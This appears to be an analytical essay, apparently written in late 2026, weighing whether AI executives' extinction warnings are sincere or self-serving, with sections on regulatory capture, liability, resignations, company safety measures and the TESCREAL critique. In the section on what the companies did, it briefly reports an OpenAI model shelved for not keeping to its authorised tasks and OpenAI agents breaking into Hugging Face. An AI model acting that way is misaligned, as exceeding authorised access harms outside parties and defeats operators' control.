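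In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether such warnings distract the public. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly American and the rest British. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits. A control group read none. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, and in the later experiments they also rated how likely and how serious those outcomes were.

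In the first and third experiments, the headlines about extinction raised ratings of how capable AI is of causing a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Concern about present harms did not consistently fall. In the first experiment, people who had read about extinction rated AI as slightly more capable of causing present harms. The only sign that extinction warnings distract from present harms came in the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after correcting for the number of tests, and the effect did not appear in the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants.

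This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry that goes to whatever they read last, though reading five headlines is a poor substitute for months of alarming news. It is much weaker evidence about governments, because a minister's staff have limited time, however worried they are. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction and treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulators as open questions.

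The limited evidence about governments does not show much distraction either. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills against deepfakes but vetoed the bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models. Swoboda and colleagues add that public interest in AI ethics, measured by Google searches, held steady or grew as talk of extinction increased. Those examples predate the alarm of September 2026. In polling after Coxon's resignation, quoted by Mowshowitz, 64 percent of voters thought AI could threaten humanity's survival, but 80 percent thought widespread job losses were likely within ten years.

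Warning of extinction would also be an unusual sales strategy. Swoboda and colleagues point out that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products. Frightening lawmakers about future AI could easily lead them to regulate the AI that companies sell now.

### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means that firms shape the regulation that ought to restrain them so that it serves them instead. Malone News gives the example of the Chicago meatpackers. In 1906 Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* disgusted the American public, and Congress passed a meat inspection law. The large packers did not oppose inspection, which had helped them sell meat in Europe since 1891. They fought to keep taxpayers paying for the inspectors, and won. The law also extended the rules to smaller competitors, who could less easily afford to comply.

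In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI, made the same accusation against Anthropic. He wrote on X that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and blamed it for state laws that hurt start-ups. A month earlier Anthropic had endorsed SB 53, a California law that makes large AI developers publish their safety plans. Amodei replied that the law exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million. In the Byline Times article *Behind the AI ‘Extinction’ Power Bid*, Ahmed (2026) accuses AI firms more broadly of using unproven warnings of extinction to justify restrictions on smaller rivals while seeking more influence over regulation.

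Amodei's second essay makes it possible to compare the charge with what he asks for. He proposes five principles for a law:

- Companies would assess the risks before training a new model or using it internally, as well as before releasing it.
- Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models, and officials could block dangerous ones.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's.
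- Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successor.
- Officials could stop the training or release of models whose safety had not kept up with their abilities.

According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei would apply these rules only to frontier companies, which build the most advanced models. Lawfare also says he has repeatedly asked lawmakers to spare smaller firms. Ahmed's version of the charge therefore fits his proposals poorly.

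Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, makes a better version of this argument. He argues that regulating frontier companies that can afford large legal teams would let the current leaders write the rules and "close the club behind them", in the words of Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A start-up would be exempt until it could compete with Anthropic, and would then have to pay all the costs of compliance at once. That could protect the leaders even if nobody intended it to.

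The waiting period is harder to explain as regulatory capture, because it would mainly slow whichever company was ahead, whose rivals could catch up during those 60 to 90 days. If Anthropic is ahead, it is asking for a rule that would put it at a disadvantage. But critics pointed out that Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October and claimed that the latest ranked first on an index of coding agents. A company that feared Google was overtaking it might also want a waiting period.

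*Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile piece on the American conservative site Hot Air, objects to the evaluators, alleging that the organisations likely to supply them have financial and personal ties to Anthropic and its founders. Lawmakers could address this by barring anyone with such ties from the job and paying the evaluators from public funds. This would be wise even if they trusted Amodei completely.

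Capture can happen even when everyone involved is sincere. The Dossier's *AI Doomers Don’t Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It* accuses both Anthropic and its more radical critics of trying to put their own friends in charge, but accepts that most of them believe in the danger. Someone who thinks a technology could kill everyone, and considers himself unusually careful, has an honest reason to want to be one of the few allowed to build it.

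### Liability

The economist Dean Baker suspects that Amodei, Altman and Musk want the government to shield their companies from lawsuits. In an article carried by The National Memo's *The Big Whine*, he lists disasters that he considers far more likely than extinction. An AI might wreck a bank's records so badly that millions of people could not prove what was in their accounts, or take over a city's traffic lights and cause crashes. Lawsuits would then bankrupt the company responsible. Baker also thinks Congress would add generous subsidies to any regulation.

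He gives no example of them asking for a shield from liability, and Amodei has since asked for the opposite. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei says that regulation should not weaken existing liability, and that complying with it "should not protect AI companies from liability". That would be a strange thing to write if he mainly wanted immunity. On subsidies, Altman has said on X that OpenAI neither has nor wants government guarantees for its data centres. Both statements are easy to make, and the companies' lobbyists may ask for something else when a bill is being drafted.

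Warning of extinction would also be an indirect way to seek a limit on damages, since extinction would leave no one to sue. A stronger objection is that a company already can't pay out more than it is worth. If an AI did a trillion dollars of damage and its maker had assets of a hundred billion, other people would bear nine tenths of the loss under current law.

### Why not stop building it?

Baker's best question is about the companies' conduct. He writes that a fertiliser company that found its product could give millions of people cancer should warn its customers, but should also stop making the fertiliser. Erickson's *The Resurgent Doomers* reports that Sacks and Vice President JD Vance have asked much the same of Anthropic.

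The usual answer is that rivals would carry on if one company closed. A fertiliser company that closes at least removes its own poison from the fields, so Baker's comparison doesn't address this. If any one of several companies could build an AI that kills everyone, closing the most careful one might make things worse. To use invented figures, if the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent with a careful company in the race and 22 percent without it, the company should stay. But if its presence makes everyone hurry, and the chance would fall to 15 percent without it, the company should close. Nobody knows the real figures, and the founders who have to estimate them stand to make billions if they conclude that staying is safer.

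Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, defends staying at the leading AI companies. According to Mowshowitz's critique, *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander would prefer a worldwide pause but doubts that one will happen. Without one, he thinks humanity's chances depend partly on having people who care about safety inside those companies, so telling all of them to leave would be a mistake. Mowshowitz answers that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop unless they have an extremely good reason. He also thinks public resignations plainly succeed in raising the alarm.

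According to Mowshowitz, Amodei gives three reasons against a pause. He fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first, he wants its benefits, and he believes that companies can build it safely. He promises to stop if Anthropic could no longer do so safely. Mowshowitz can't find an explanation of how Amodei would know that, and wants him to say whether he would support a pause that included everyone. That question is a good test, because Amodei would have to say yes if competition were his only reason for continuing.

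Amodei also has a personal reason to want the benefits of AI. He told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz in 2025 that his father had died in 2006 after a long illness, and that a few years later a new treatment allowed doctors to nearly always cure the disease, which had previously killed about half of patients. He said it made him angry when people called him a doomer who wanted to slow everything down, because the cure had come slightly too late to save his father.

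Amodei stated this motive while defending himself, but it fits what he did at the time. He moved from theoretical physics to biology, and La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* notes that he did not turn to AI until 2014. The motive also explains how someone could sincerely fear AI and still want it soon. A critic could say that grief drives Amodei, as critics say of Kurzweil. But his grief supports only the claim that delays in medicine lead to deaths, which is true whoever says it. It is not evidence of how many lives faster AI would save, or how large a risk of extinction would be worth taking to save them.

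### Alexander's reply to the cynics

In October 2026 Alexander argued on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that the stories about hype, distraction and capture are all "clearly false". He gave three reasons: experts outside the companies are just as worried, the companies' leaders said the same things before they had companies, and the supposed plots would be incredibly dumb.

His main evidence for the first is a survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences. He dates the survey to 2024 and says most respondents were academics without company ties. More than half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and 72 percent wanted safety research to get more priority. The survey belongs to a series that Katja Grace has led since 2016, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

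In the previous round, in October 2023, the answers varied with the wording. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that between 38 and 51 percent of 2,778 researchers, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. When the question used the wording Alexander quotes, the median answer was 5 percent and the average 16.2, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). So "more than half" could reflect growing worry since 2023 or only a different question. The wording Alexander quotes also includes disempowerment, which people might survive, though many headlines in 2024 mentioned only the end of humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to such coverage.

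Only about 15 percent of the researchers Grace's team contacted in 2023 took part. If everyone who didn't respond was unworried, the 38 percent would fall to about 6 percent of those contacted. That is an extreme assumption, and the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. But people who worry about AI may be more willing to answer questions about it. At a Harvard event on AI risk, the audience's median answer to a similar question was between 40 and 60 percent, roughly ten times the researchers' figure. The audience had chosen to attend, so the gap shows how far self-selection can move the result.

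Alexander also names Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three scientists who shared the Turing Award for deep learning, the method behind modern AI. He says neither had ties to a major AI company, which was true of Hinton only after he left Google in 2023. The third winner, Yann LeCun, runs an AI company valued at $3 billion and says he isn't worried. The argument that profit motivates the warnings should apply equally to his lack of concern.

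This evidence can't show that people outside the companies are "just as worried" as people inside, because Alexander doesn't compare the two groups. He needs only the weaker claim that many researchers with nothing to sell are worried, and the survey supports that. But some outsiders are less independent than they look. In *The Flood* (July 2026), Leicht expected that employees of AI companies would soon become very rich from selling shares, and that many would donate to political work on AI safety. An organisation hoping for those donations has a financial link to the companies, even if it criticises them.

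His second reason is the strongest. On 27 October 2013, Amodei discussed how to prevent superintelligence from destroying humanity with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, in a conversation whose transcript runs to 62 pages. OpenAI did not yet exist, and Amodei did not work in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said in a podcast interview that he mainly worked on safety, and he worried about an arms race in which companies would neglect it. That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who proposed a coalition of AI companies to avoid such a race. Hedley recalls that Greg Brockman kept returning to how OpenAI could raise money and win.

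Musk and Altman had also given their warnings before they founded OpenAI. But people can use an old and sincere belief commercially by choosing when to mention it, which parts to stress and what to ask for in return. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) list ways in which such warnings help companies whether or not the speakers mean them. The warnings make the companies' technology sound powerful, attract staff who want important work and encourage investment. Academics and charities who discuss the same danger, they add, can unintentionally promote the companies' interests. Alexander's dates refute the claim that executives made the danger up, but Serazio did not make that claim.

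The third reason is that the plots would be too foolish to attempt. A company that frightened people to win friendly rules would be taking an enormous risk, because they might demand restrictions or a ban instead. The results so far support this. In a national poll that Mowshowitz quotes, nearly eight in ten Americans wanted to slow or stop AI development, and members of Congress have announced a bill to ban superintelligence.

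But companies do sometimes attempt foolish things, and what harms the industry may help one firm within it. The warnings have not obviously hurt Anthropic, which Hot Air says went public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. That doesn't show that the warnings raised the price, since the company also has a product that people pay for. Cook suggests a more sensible motive, which is that the executives want to look responsible so that politicians leave them alone and worried researchers don't resign. Keeping staff matters when so few people can do the work. Avoiding regulation fits Amodei poorly as a motive, because someone hoping to do that would hardly ask Congress for officials with the power to stop his training runs.

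### People who had something to lose

Warnings from some former employees are harder to dismiss as a sales pitch than warnings from executives, because those employees risked money to speak out. Daniel Kokotajlo, who has put the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80 percent, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it. Alexander writes that this could have cost him $2 million in shares. OpenAI later said it would not take back shares that former employees had already earned, but Kokotajlo did not know that when he refused. It is hard to explain his refusal as an attempt to raise OpenAI's share price.

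According to Alexander, Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in Anthropic shares. Coxon wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that "This is not a marketing stunt." Malone News notes that The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive report on him eighteen minutes before he posted his thread. This shows he had planned the publicity, as most people would if they wanted the public to listen. He gained fame and perhaps a future career, but if he had wanted to be rich, he would have done better to wait for his shares.

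Someone who expects the world to end within ten years has less use for money in twenty, so the sacrifice is smaller for Coxon than it would be for a person who thought AI was harmless. That difference is why the sacrifice is good evidence that he means what he says.

Hinton's departure from Google was less of a sacrifice. He was 75, at the end of a successful career, and probably had little need of the salary. Swoboda and colleagues report that he left mainly to be free to criticise Google. Hinton himself said at the time that he wanted to discuss the dangers of AI without having to consider the effect on Google, which he thought had acted responsibly. Either way, he had nothing to sell, and he was warning people about his own life's work. He has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 50 percent.

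Resignations are a poor guide to what most employees think, because worried employees are the most likely to leave and to make news when they do. Robert O'Callahan, who resigned from Google rather than help design faster AI chips, got attention that his colleagues who stayed did not. Employees who stay may be worried too. Hubinger puts the risk at least as high as Coxon does and kept his job, perhaps because he thinks he can reduce the risk from inside, because he likes the job, or, quite possibly, both.

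### What the companies did

In November 2026 Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve the model's security and alignment. It also held back the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. It moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, with more than a hundred to follow, and placed a fourteen-day ban on using each new model that advances the frontier to help build its successors. Amodei said no security incident had caused the delay.

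Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If he is right, the delay is evidence that he means what he says, because a company interested only in winning would have used the time. But outsiders have only Anthropic's word for the reason, and a delay caused by a shortage of chips or an unfinished design would look the same to them. Amodei also described these measures as experiments, so Anthropic can drop them when they become inconvenient.

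Outside evaluators working inside the companies could check such claims. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give evaluators access similar to an employee's. Mowshowitz reports that the companies have let evaluators in but have not given them everything they were promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

OpenAI has also held back some of its work. Axios reported in August 2026 that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. In September Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests. Shelving a finished product costs a company more than writing an essay. But OpenAI's agents had broken into another company, Hugging Face, in July. A second such incident could have brought lawsuits and ruined OpenAI's share sale, so a purely selfish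 company might also have shelved the model.

Other evidence suggests that Anthropic is racing its competitors. In early 2025 it was hurrying to release Claude 3.7 Sonnet while closing an investment round that valued it at more than $60 billion, according to a press profile reposted by Readwise. In February 2026 the company dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, Semafor reported. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

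The dropped pledge is the best evidence against Anthropic. The company made it when keeping it required little sacrifice and withdrew it when keeping it might have meant losing to its rivals, as the interest hypothesis predicts. Anthropic can answer that pausing alone achieves nothing if rivals carry on, but that was equally true when it made the pledge. On the other hand, the delay in November went further than the weakened policy seems to have required, since Amodei himself says that no American company has much of a lead.

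The lobbying records differ by company. According to Belshaw in *AIs and alignment with human values*, OpenAI lobbied for lighter rules while publicly calling for more oversight. In 2024 OpenAI opposed the Californian bill on catastrophic risks that Newsom vetoed. Anthropic asked for amendments to that bill and then judged that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. The bill covered only the largest models, so a company trying to capture regulation as Le Pogam describes might have been expected to welcome it.

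Leicht notes that the industry has also long wanted a federal law that overrides many state AI laws. A large company would find one national rulebook easier to influence than fifty state legislatures. Amodei publicly opposed a 2025 attempt to override state laws without setting any federal rules, and he wants states to stay free to pass stricter rules than the federal government in most areas. By September 2026 OpenAI was calling for mandatory national safety rules and supporting four Californian bills. Chris Lehane, who had run political campaigns for Airbnb, wrote OpenAI's essay on the subject, which ended with a section headed "Use the window".

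## Charges against the movement as a whole

In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, the philosopher Émile Torres accepts that Microsoft and Google want profits but argues that a set of beliefs common in Silicon Valley does just as much to explain why companies are racing to build AI. Two other charges against the movement are that transhumanism is a substitute religion and that some technologists would accept machines replacing humanity.

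### A substitute religion

The historian David Noble argued in *The Religion of Technology* (1997) that modern engineering inherited a hope from medieval Christians, who thought the practical arts might help people recover the perfection Adam had lost. He saw the same hope in space travel, AI and genetic engineering. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the religion scholar Robert Geraci compared popular books by roboticists and futurists with ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. He found that both promise that a deeply flawed world will give way to a new one, where people will live in better bodies.

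The philosopher John Gray's *The Immortalization Commission* (2011) covers English psychical researchers who looked for messages from the dead and the Bolsheviks who preserved Lenin's corpse. Gray thinks both groups wanted science to provide the escape from death that religion had promised, and that believers in the Singularity want the same.

| Christian belief | Counterpart that critics see | A difference |
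|---|---|---|
| Resurrection of the dead | Reviving people from cryonic storage | It can work only if freezing preserves the brain |
| The immortal soul | An uploaded mind | Somebody could delete it |
| The end of days | The Singularity | Kurzweil bases his date on trends that others can check |
| An all-powerful God | Superintelligent AI | People would build it, and it might kill them |
| The last judgement | Nothing obvious | Money would probably matter more than conduct |

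Transhumanist hopes do resemble Christian ones, and Kurzweil's hope of recreating his father is close to the idea of resurrection. But the resemblance could have several explanations. Engineers may have inherited Christian hopes, as Noble believed. Religions and transhumanists may also have responded separately to most people's wish not to die. Or critics may be selecting the matches, since Christianity contains so many ideas that almost any ambitious plan will resemble one of them.

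In at least one case, a religious idea plausibly influenced later technology. Nikolai Fyodorov, a devout librarian in nineteenth-century Moscow, taught that people had a duty to resurrect all their ancestors by scientific means and to settle other planets to make room for them. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky studied as a teenager in the library where Fyodorov worked, and later published the equation that relates a rocket's change in speed to the fuel it burns. If Fyodorov inspired him, as historians often suggest, then rocketry comes partly from a religious hope of raising the dead. The equation is still correct, and rejecting it because of its origin would be an example of the genetic fallacy.

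The charge also applies to far more people than critics of technologists usually intend. Gray himself sees communism and the liberal faith in progress as versions of Christian belief. Farman reports that Robert Ettinger, who founded the cryonics movement, made the same charge against his opponents, calling communism and Western humanism the "principal secular religions". In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan replies to Torres that atheists have looked for meaning in improving this world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933, and sees nothing sinister in that.

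Some transhumanists already have a religion, so they don't need a substitute for one. Farman describes the anthropologist Jon Bialecki's study of Mormon transhumanists. Bialecki says the two sets of ideas "rhyme", since Mormons believe that people can become gods. Farman objects that Geraci's approach overlooks what is new in transhumanism, including its technologies and its ideas about what a person is.

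The comparison is more useful as a criticism of how someone holds a belief. If a forecaster kept promising deliverance after several predicted dates had passed, and never asked why they were wrong, a comparison to failed prophets would be fair. But it would require a record of the forecaster's predictions, and it would count only against that forecaster.

### Seven movements in one acronym

Torres coined the word TESCREAL while writing a paper with Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist. It stands for seven movements, in roughly the order in which they appeared:

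- Transhumanism.
- Extropianism, a Californian movement of the late 1980s and 1990s that believed in perpetual progress and self-transformation.
- Singularitarianism, the expectation that the Singularity will help bring about a much better world.
- Cosmism, here meaning the hope of the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and others that people will merge with technology and spread through the universe.
- Rationalism, a community that grew up around Eliezer Yudkowsky's website LessWrong and tries to improve people's reasoning.
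- Effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to do as much good as possible.
- Longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

Gebru and Torres drew on leading members' writings, on press investigations of who funds whom, and on histories of eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by influencing who has children. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises their case, which has roughly this structure:

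1. The seven movements grew out of one another and share many members.
2. Eugenicists developed transhumanism, and today's members still share some of their attitudes, such as a preoccupation with IQ.
3. People from these movements founded, funded or led the companies that are trying to build AGI.
4. Their writings present AGI as the way to a perfect future.
5. Therefore, these beliefs drive the race to build AGI, which continues the eugenic tradition.

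Gebru and Torres's conclusion is about motives. On *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page on the website of Gebru's research institute, DAIR, they write about the framework that "motivates much of this goal".

There is good evidence for the first premise and for much of the third. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind, also co-founded two organisations that work on existential risk. DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel in 2010 through the Singularity Summit, a conference for people who took the idea of a singularity seriously. Thiel became one of their first investors. Few ordinary investors would then have paid for research on human-level AI, so DeepMind might not have got started without people who believed in it.

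The argument explains the present less well. Since ChatGPT's release, companies have had obvious commercial reasons to build the most capable AI they can, whatever their executives believe. According to Jaiswal, Gebru and Torres admit that not everyone working on AGI shares the beliefs, but maintain that the beliefs drive the race anyway. They could be right about how the race began, but it would very likely continue even if every believer resigned.

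Torres also defines a "TESCREAList" in two ways in the same Truthdig article, first as someone who endorses most or all of the seven movements and then as anyone with links to more than one. Someone who gives to malaria charities through effective altruism and reads LessWrong fits the second definition but may reject the other five movements. Claims about what TESCREALists want require the stricter definition, but the looser one makes the group look large. Only a few people call themselves TESCREALists, including the investor Marc Andreessen, who for a time put the label in his Twitter profile.

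### The eugenic roots

Julian Huxley, who coined "transhumanism", was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. But his connection to the present movement is looser than the shared name suggests. According to Farman, Huxley's 1957 essay on transhumanism recommended "techniques of spiritual development" and left out space travel and machines, although he speculated about technology elsewhere. Ettinger adopted the word "transhuman" in a 1972 book without mentioning Julian, though he wrote several pages about Julian's brother Aldous. Descent from Julian Huxley is not enough to make a movement eugenic, since he was also the first president of the British Humanist Association and the first head of UNESCO.

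Evidence about living people is more relevant. Torres found a 1990s email to the Extropian mailing list in which Nick Bostrom claimed that black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. Bostrom apologised in 2023 and said he rejected the email utterly. Torres objects that Bostrom apologised for the slur without withdrawing the claim. Torres also cites a Vox report in which a former effective altruist said the movement's leaders had tested a scoring system that took points off members with an IQ below 120.

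Such evidence is a serious consideration for anyone deciding whether to trust the people involved, and its weight doesn't depend on anything Huxley did or believed. It is weak evidence about other members, who didn't write the email or design the scoring system.

Torres calls transhumanism "liberal eugenics", a term for enhancement that individuals or parents choose. This is an important difference from the old eugenics, whose worst crimes, such as forced sterilisation, depended on compulsion. Critics can still reasonably worry that voluntary enhancement would encourage contempt for people considered less intelligent.

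### What the members disagree about

James Hughes, a sociologist and former president of the World Transhumanist Association, and Eli Sennesh, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, answered the thesis in their essay "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL". They share some of the criticisms, especially of the billionaires. But they argue that each of the seven philosophies has a progressive wing that Gebru and Torres ignore, and that condemning all seven makes it harder to think about new technology when people most need to. They were still contesting the acronym in July 2025 on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times*.

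The links Gebru and Torres describe are mostly public, so calling their thesis a conspiracy theory goes too far. The objection that transhumanists disagree among themselves is stronger. Farman, who is not sympathetic to the movement, says its free-market wing dominates in Silicon Valley, but he also describes social democrats like Hughes, a Black transhumanist theology of liberation, and Russian transhumanists whose ideas centre on kinship rather than the individual.

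The deepest disagreement is over AI. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research indefinitely because he thinks it will kill everyone, whereas Andreessen considers building AI a moral duty. Brennan accepts that they share assumptions that would surprise an outsider, such as that human minds aren't unique and that humanity's descendants should spread across the stars, but compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in voting and free speech. The acronym can help a newcomer follow the conversation, but nobody could use it to predict whether a member wants to build AI or ban it.

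In *Against TESCREALISM*, a blogger responds to Torres's argument that these ideologies are very influential in AI by saying that the Democratic Party's politics are too, yet nobody adds them to the bundle. Torres could fairly answer that Democrats didn't set up companies to build a superintelligence. For influence to count, there must be evidence that the belief affected a decision.

People on both sides have a personal stake. Hughes is defending a movement he once led. Brennan calls the subject "a personal issue" for Torres, who was a longtermist before deciding that the view was dangerous. Torres could have come away with inside knowledge, a grievance, or both, but neither would affect whether the seven movements share members.

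### Longtermism and very large numbers

Torres regards longtermism as the most dangerous part of the bundle because of the arithmetic behind some versions of it. Bostrom has estimated that the future could contain 10^58 digital people. On that figure, an action that lowers the chance of extinction by only 1 in 10^40 would save this many lives on average:

10^58 × 10^−40 = 10^18

That is more than a hundred million times the number of people alive today. Someone who fully accepted the calculation could use it to justify almost any sacrifice of people living now, and Torres fears that someone will do so.

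Brennan replies that philosophers in these movements generally treat such results as paradoxes and look for ways to avoid them. Brennan adds that people who worry about AI don't rely on tiny probabilities in practice, because they think the danger is large and near. If there were a 10 percent chance that AI would kill all eight billion people, the expected loss would be 800 million lives, without counting anyone in the future. So fear of AI isn't good evidence that someone is a longtermist.

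Longtermism makes a clearer difference when a choice would harm people now. Yudkowsky has proposed a treaty that would allow military strikes on data centres even at the risk of nuclear war. Torres thinks Yudkowsky accepts that risk because enough people would survive a nuclear war to reach the stars eventually. Brennan answers that governments have weighed other threats against nuclear war since 1945, and that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research without explaining who would enforce it. Both replies have some merit, but neither removes the worry that a powerful person could justify harming people today for the sake of trillions not yet born.

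### Studies of what executives write

If the leaders of the industry shared one ideology, their writings should show it. Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, looked for a related belief, an excessive trust in technology as the answer to social problems. He began with 19 powerful executives and investors and ended up with 14 texts by seven of them: Altman, Amodei, Andreessen, Vinod Khosla, Sundar Pichai, Mustafa Suleyman and Hemant Taneja. He labelled individual sentences as expressing or countering this trust, gave some labels double weight, and adjusted for length. He then calculated two scores:

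adherence = pro − anti

balance = smaller of the two ÷ (pro + anti)

A text with 10 points for the doctrine and 5 against it has an adherence of 5 and a balance of one third. A balance of zero means the text is completely one-sided.

The texts varied widely. Both of Andreessen's were strongly in favour and one-sided, while Amodei's 2023 remarks on his company's safety policy were strongly against. Pérez-Urbina concluded that the group isn't monolithic, but he also found common habits. Ten of the 14 texts combined visions of a near-perfect future with the claim that technology is the main driver of progress. In all but one, the writer acknowledged risks and then justified them, played them down or proposed a technical remedy. The exception was Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which acknowledged no risks.

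The scores depend heavily on the labels. Acknowledging a risk counts as one point against the doctrine, and proposing a technical remedy counts as two points for it. An engineer who warned that a bridge might collapse and suggested stronger cables would therefore be scored as a believer in technological supremacy. Pérez-Urbina calls his paper an "anti-TSD piece of discourse", using his abbreviation for the doctrine, and doesn't report that anyone else checked his labels.

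He also found that five of the seven became more favourable between their first text and their second. If each had been equally likely to become more or less favourable, five or more would have become more favourable about 23 percent of the time, so this could easily be chance. The two texts also often differed in purpose and audience, as he acknowledges.

Pérez-Urbina says that the scores don't measure what anyone believes, and he leaves motives to future interviews. He is less careful about the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI. He takes the fact that 18 of the 19 didn't sign it as a sign that they disagreed with the emphasis on safety. Some probably did, but an executive might also refuse because the lawyers objected or a pause seemed unworkable. Musk, the only one who signed, had published nothing long enough for the study to include.

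In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) draws a stronger conclusion from a theoretical analysis of AI leaders' statements. He defines deep hype as promises about a future so distant and vague that nobody can check them now, and argues that it serves a "cyberlibertarian and longtermist programme" to escape democratic control. The definition is useful. But he treats longtermists as people who reject democratic regulation, when a person can care about future generations and also want strict laws. Amodei has asked for officials with the power to stop his company's training runs. Belsunces Gonçalves also shows that grand promises attract venture capital, which gives executives a reason to make them whether or not they believe them. That supports the interest hypothesis at least as well as the idea of a shared creed.

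### From a text to a person

Arguments about whole movements fail most often when a critic infers one member's motives from the movement's texts. The member may never have read the text, may reject the relevant part, or may accept it but act for some other reason. Suppose, hypothetically, that 60 percent of members accept a certain claim and half of those members act mainly because of it. The claim then explains the conduct of 30 percent of all members, and a critic who assumes it explains a particular member's conduct will be wrong 70 percent of the time.

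Bostrom's list of existential disasters includes a future in which people survive but never develop into posthumans, beings with abilities far beyond those of present humans. Farman cites this as evidence that transhumanists put superintelligence above human interests. But Bostrom's posthumans could be people who had lived for centuries and improved their own minds, and someone can regret that they might never exist without wanting to sacrifice anybody for them. Even if Farman is right about Bostrom, taking a longevity drug doesn't commit someone to Bostrom's views.

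Musk's case shows that endorsing a movement's ideas can be a poor predictor of later actions. Truthdig reports that he called a book on longtermism by William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, "a close match for my philosophy". Effective altruism began with efforts to help the world's poorest people, but Musk later led the office that cut American foreign aid.

Some writers have welcomed the replacement of humanity. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that intelligent machines would be our descendants, and that we would eventually fade away like aged parents. Critics have attributed similar wishes to Larry Page and Peter Thiel, based on a single remark by Page and a single pause by Thiel.

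### Larry Page and the "speciesist"

Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly called Musk a "speciesist" during an argument about AI at a party in California's Napa Valley. Musk has told the story many times, including on Fox News in 2023. The physicist Max Tegmark, who says he was there, described the argument in his book *Life 3.0* (2017). Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk dates it to 2013 and The New York Times to 2015, so memories may be unreliable or the two men may have argued more than once.

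In Tegmark's version, Page said that life would have to be digital to spread through the galaxy, and he worried that excessive fear of AI would delay this. When Musk asked how Page could be sure that digital life wouldn't destroy everything people care about, Page accused him of treating some forms of life as inferior because they were made of silicon. In Isaacson's version, Page asked why it would matter if machines surpassed humans, since that would simply be the next stage of evolution.

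Isaacson's account is more damaging to Page than Tegmark's. Tegmark associates Page with the view that freeing digital minds will almost certainly turn out well, and someone who believed that could be reckless about the danger without wanting anyone to die. In Isaacson's account, Page sounds as if he might not mind if humans lost their place. Isaacson interviewed Musk at length, who had become Page's rival. Tegmark is a more independent witness, though he ran an institute that received $10 million from Musk. Page doesn't seem to have given his own version in public.

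Calling someone a "speciesist" is weaker evidence than people assume that the speaker wants machines to replace humans. The psychologist Richard Ryder coined "speciesism" in 1970 to criticise the mistreatment of animals, and people who object to speciesism don't usually want animals to replace humans. Similarly, someone who thinks a conscious machine would deserve moral consideration could want both humans and machines to flourish.

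While Page was running Google, it also started Calico, a company that researches how to extend human life. That investment would be odd if Page looked forward to humanity's disappearance, though it doesn't prove he cared about humanity, because Google hoped to profit from it.

### Peter Thiel's pause

Thiel, who co-founded PayPal, has long argued against accepting death. In 2006 he gave $3.5 million to Aubrey de Grey's research on ageing. In a 2009 essay he said he stood against "the ideology of the inevitability of the death of every individual", and in 2015 he told The Washington Post that he had always felt death was a terrible thing and preferred to fight it. He has signed up for cryonics, though he said in 2023 that he didn't necessarily expect it to work and thought of it more as an ideological statement.

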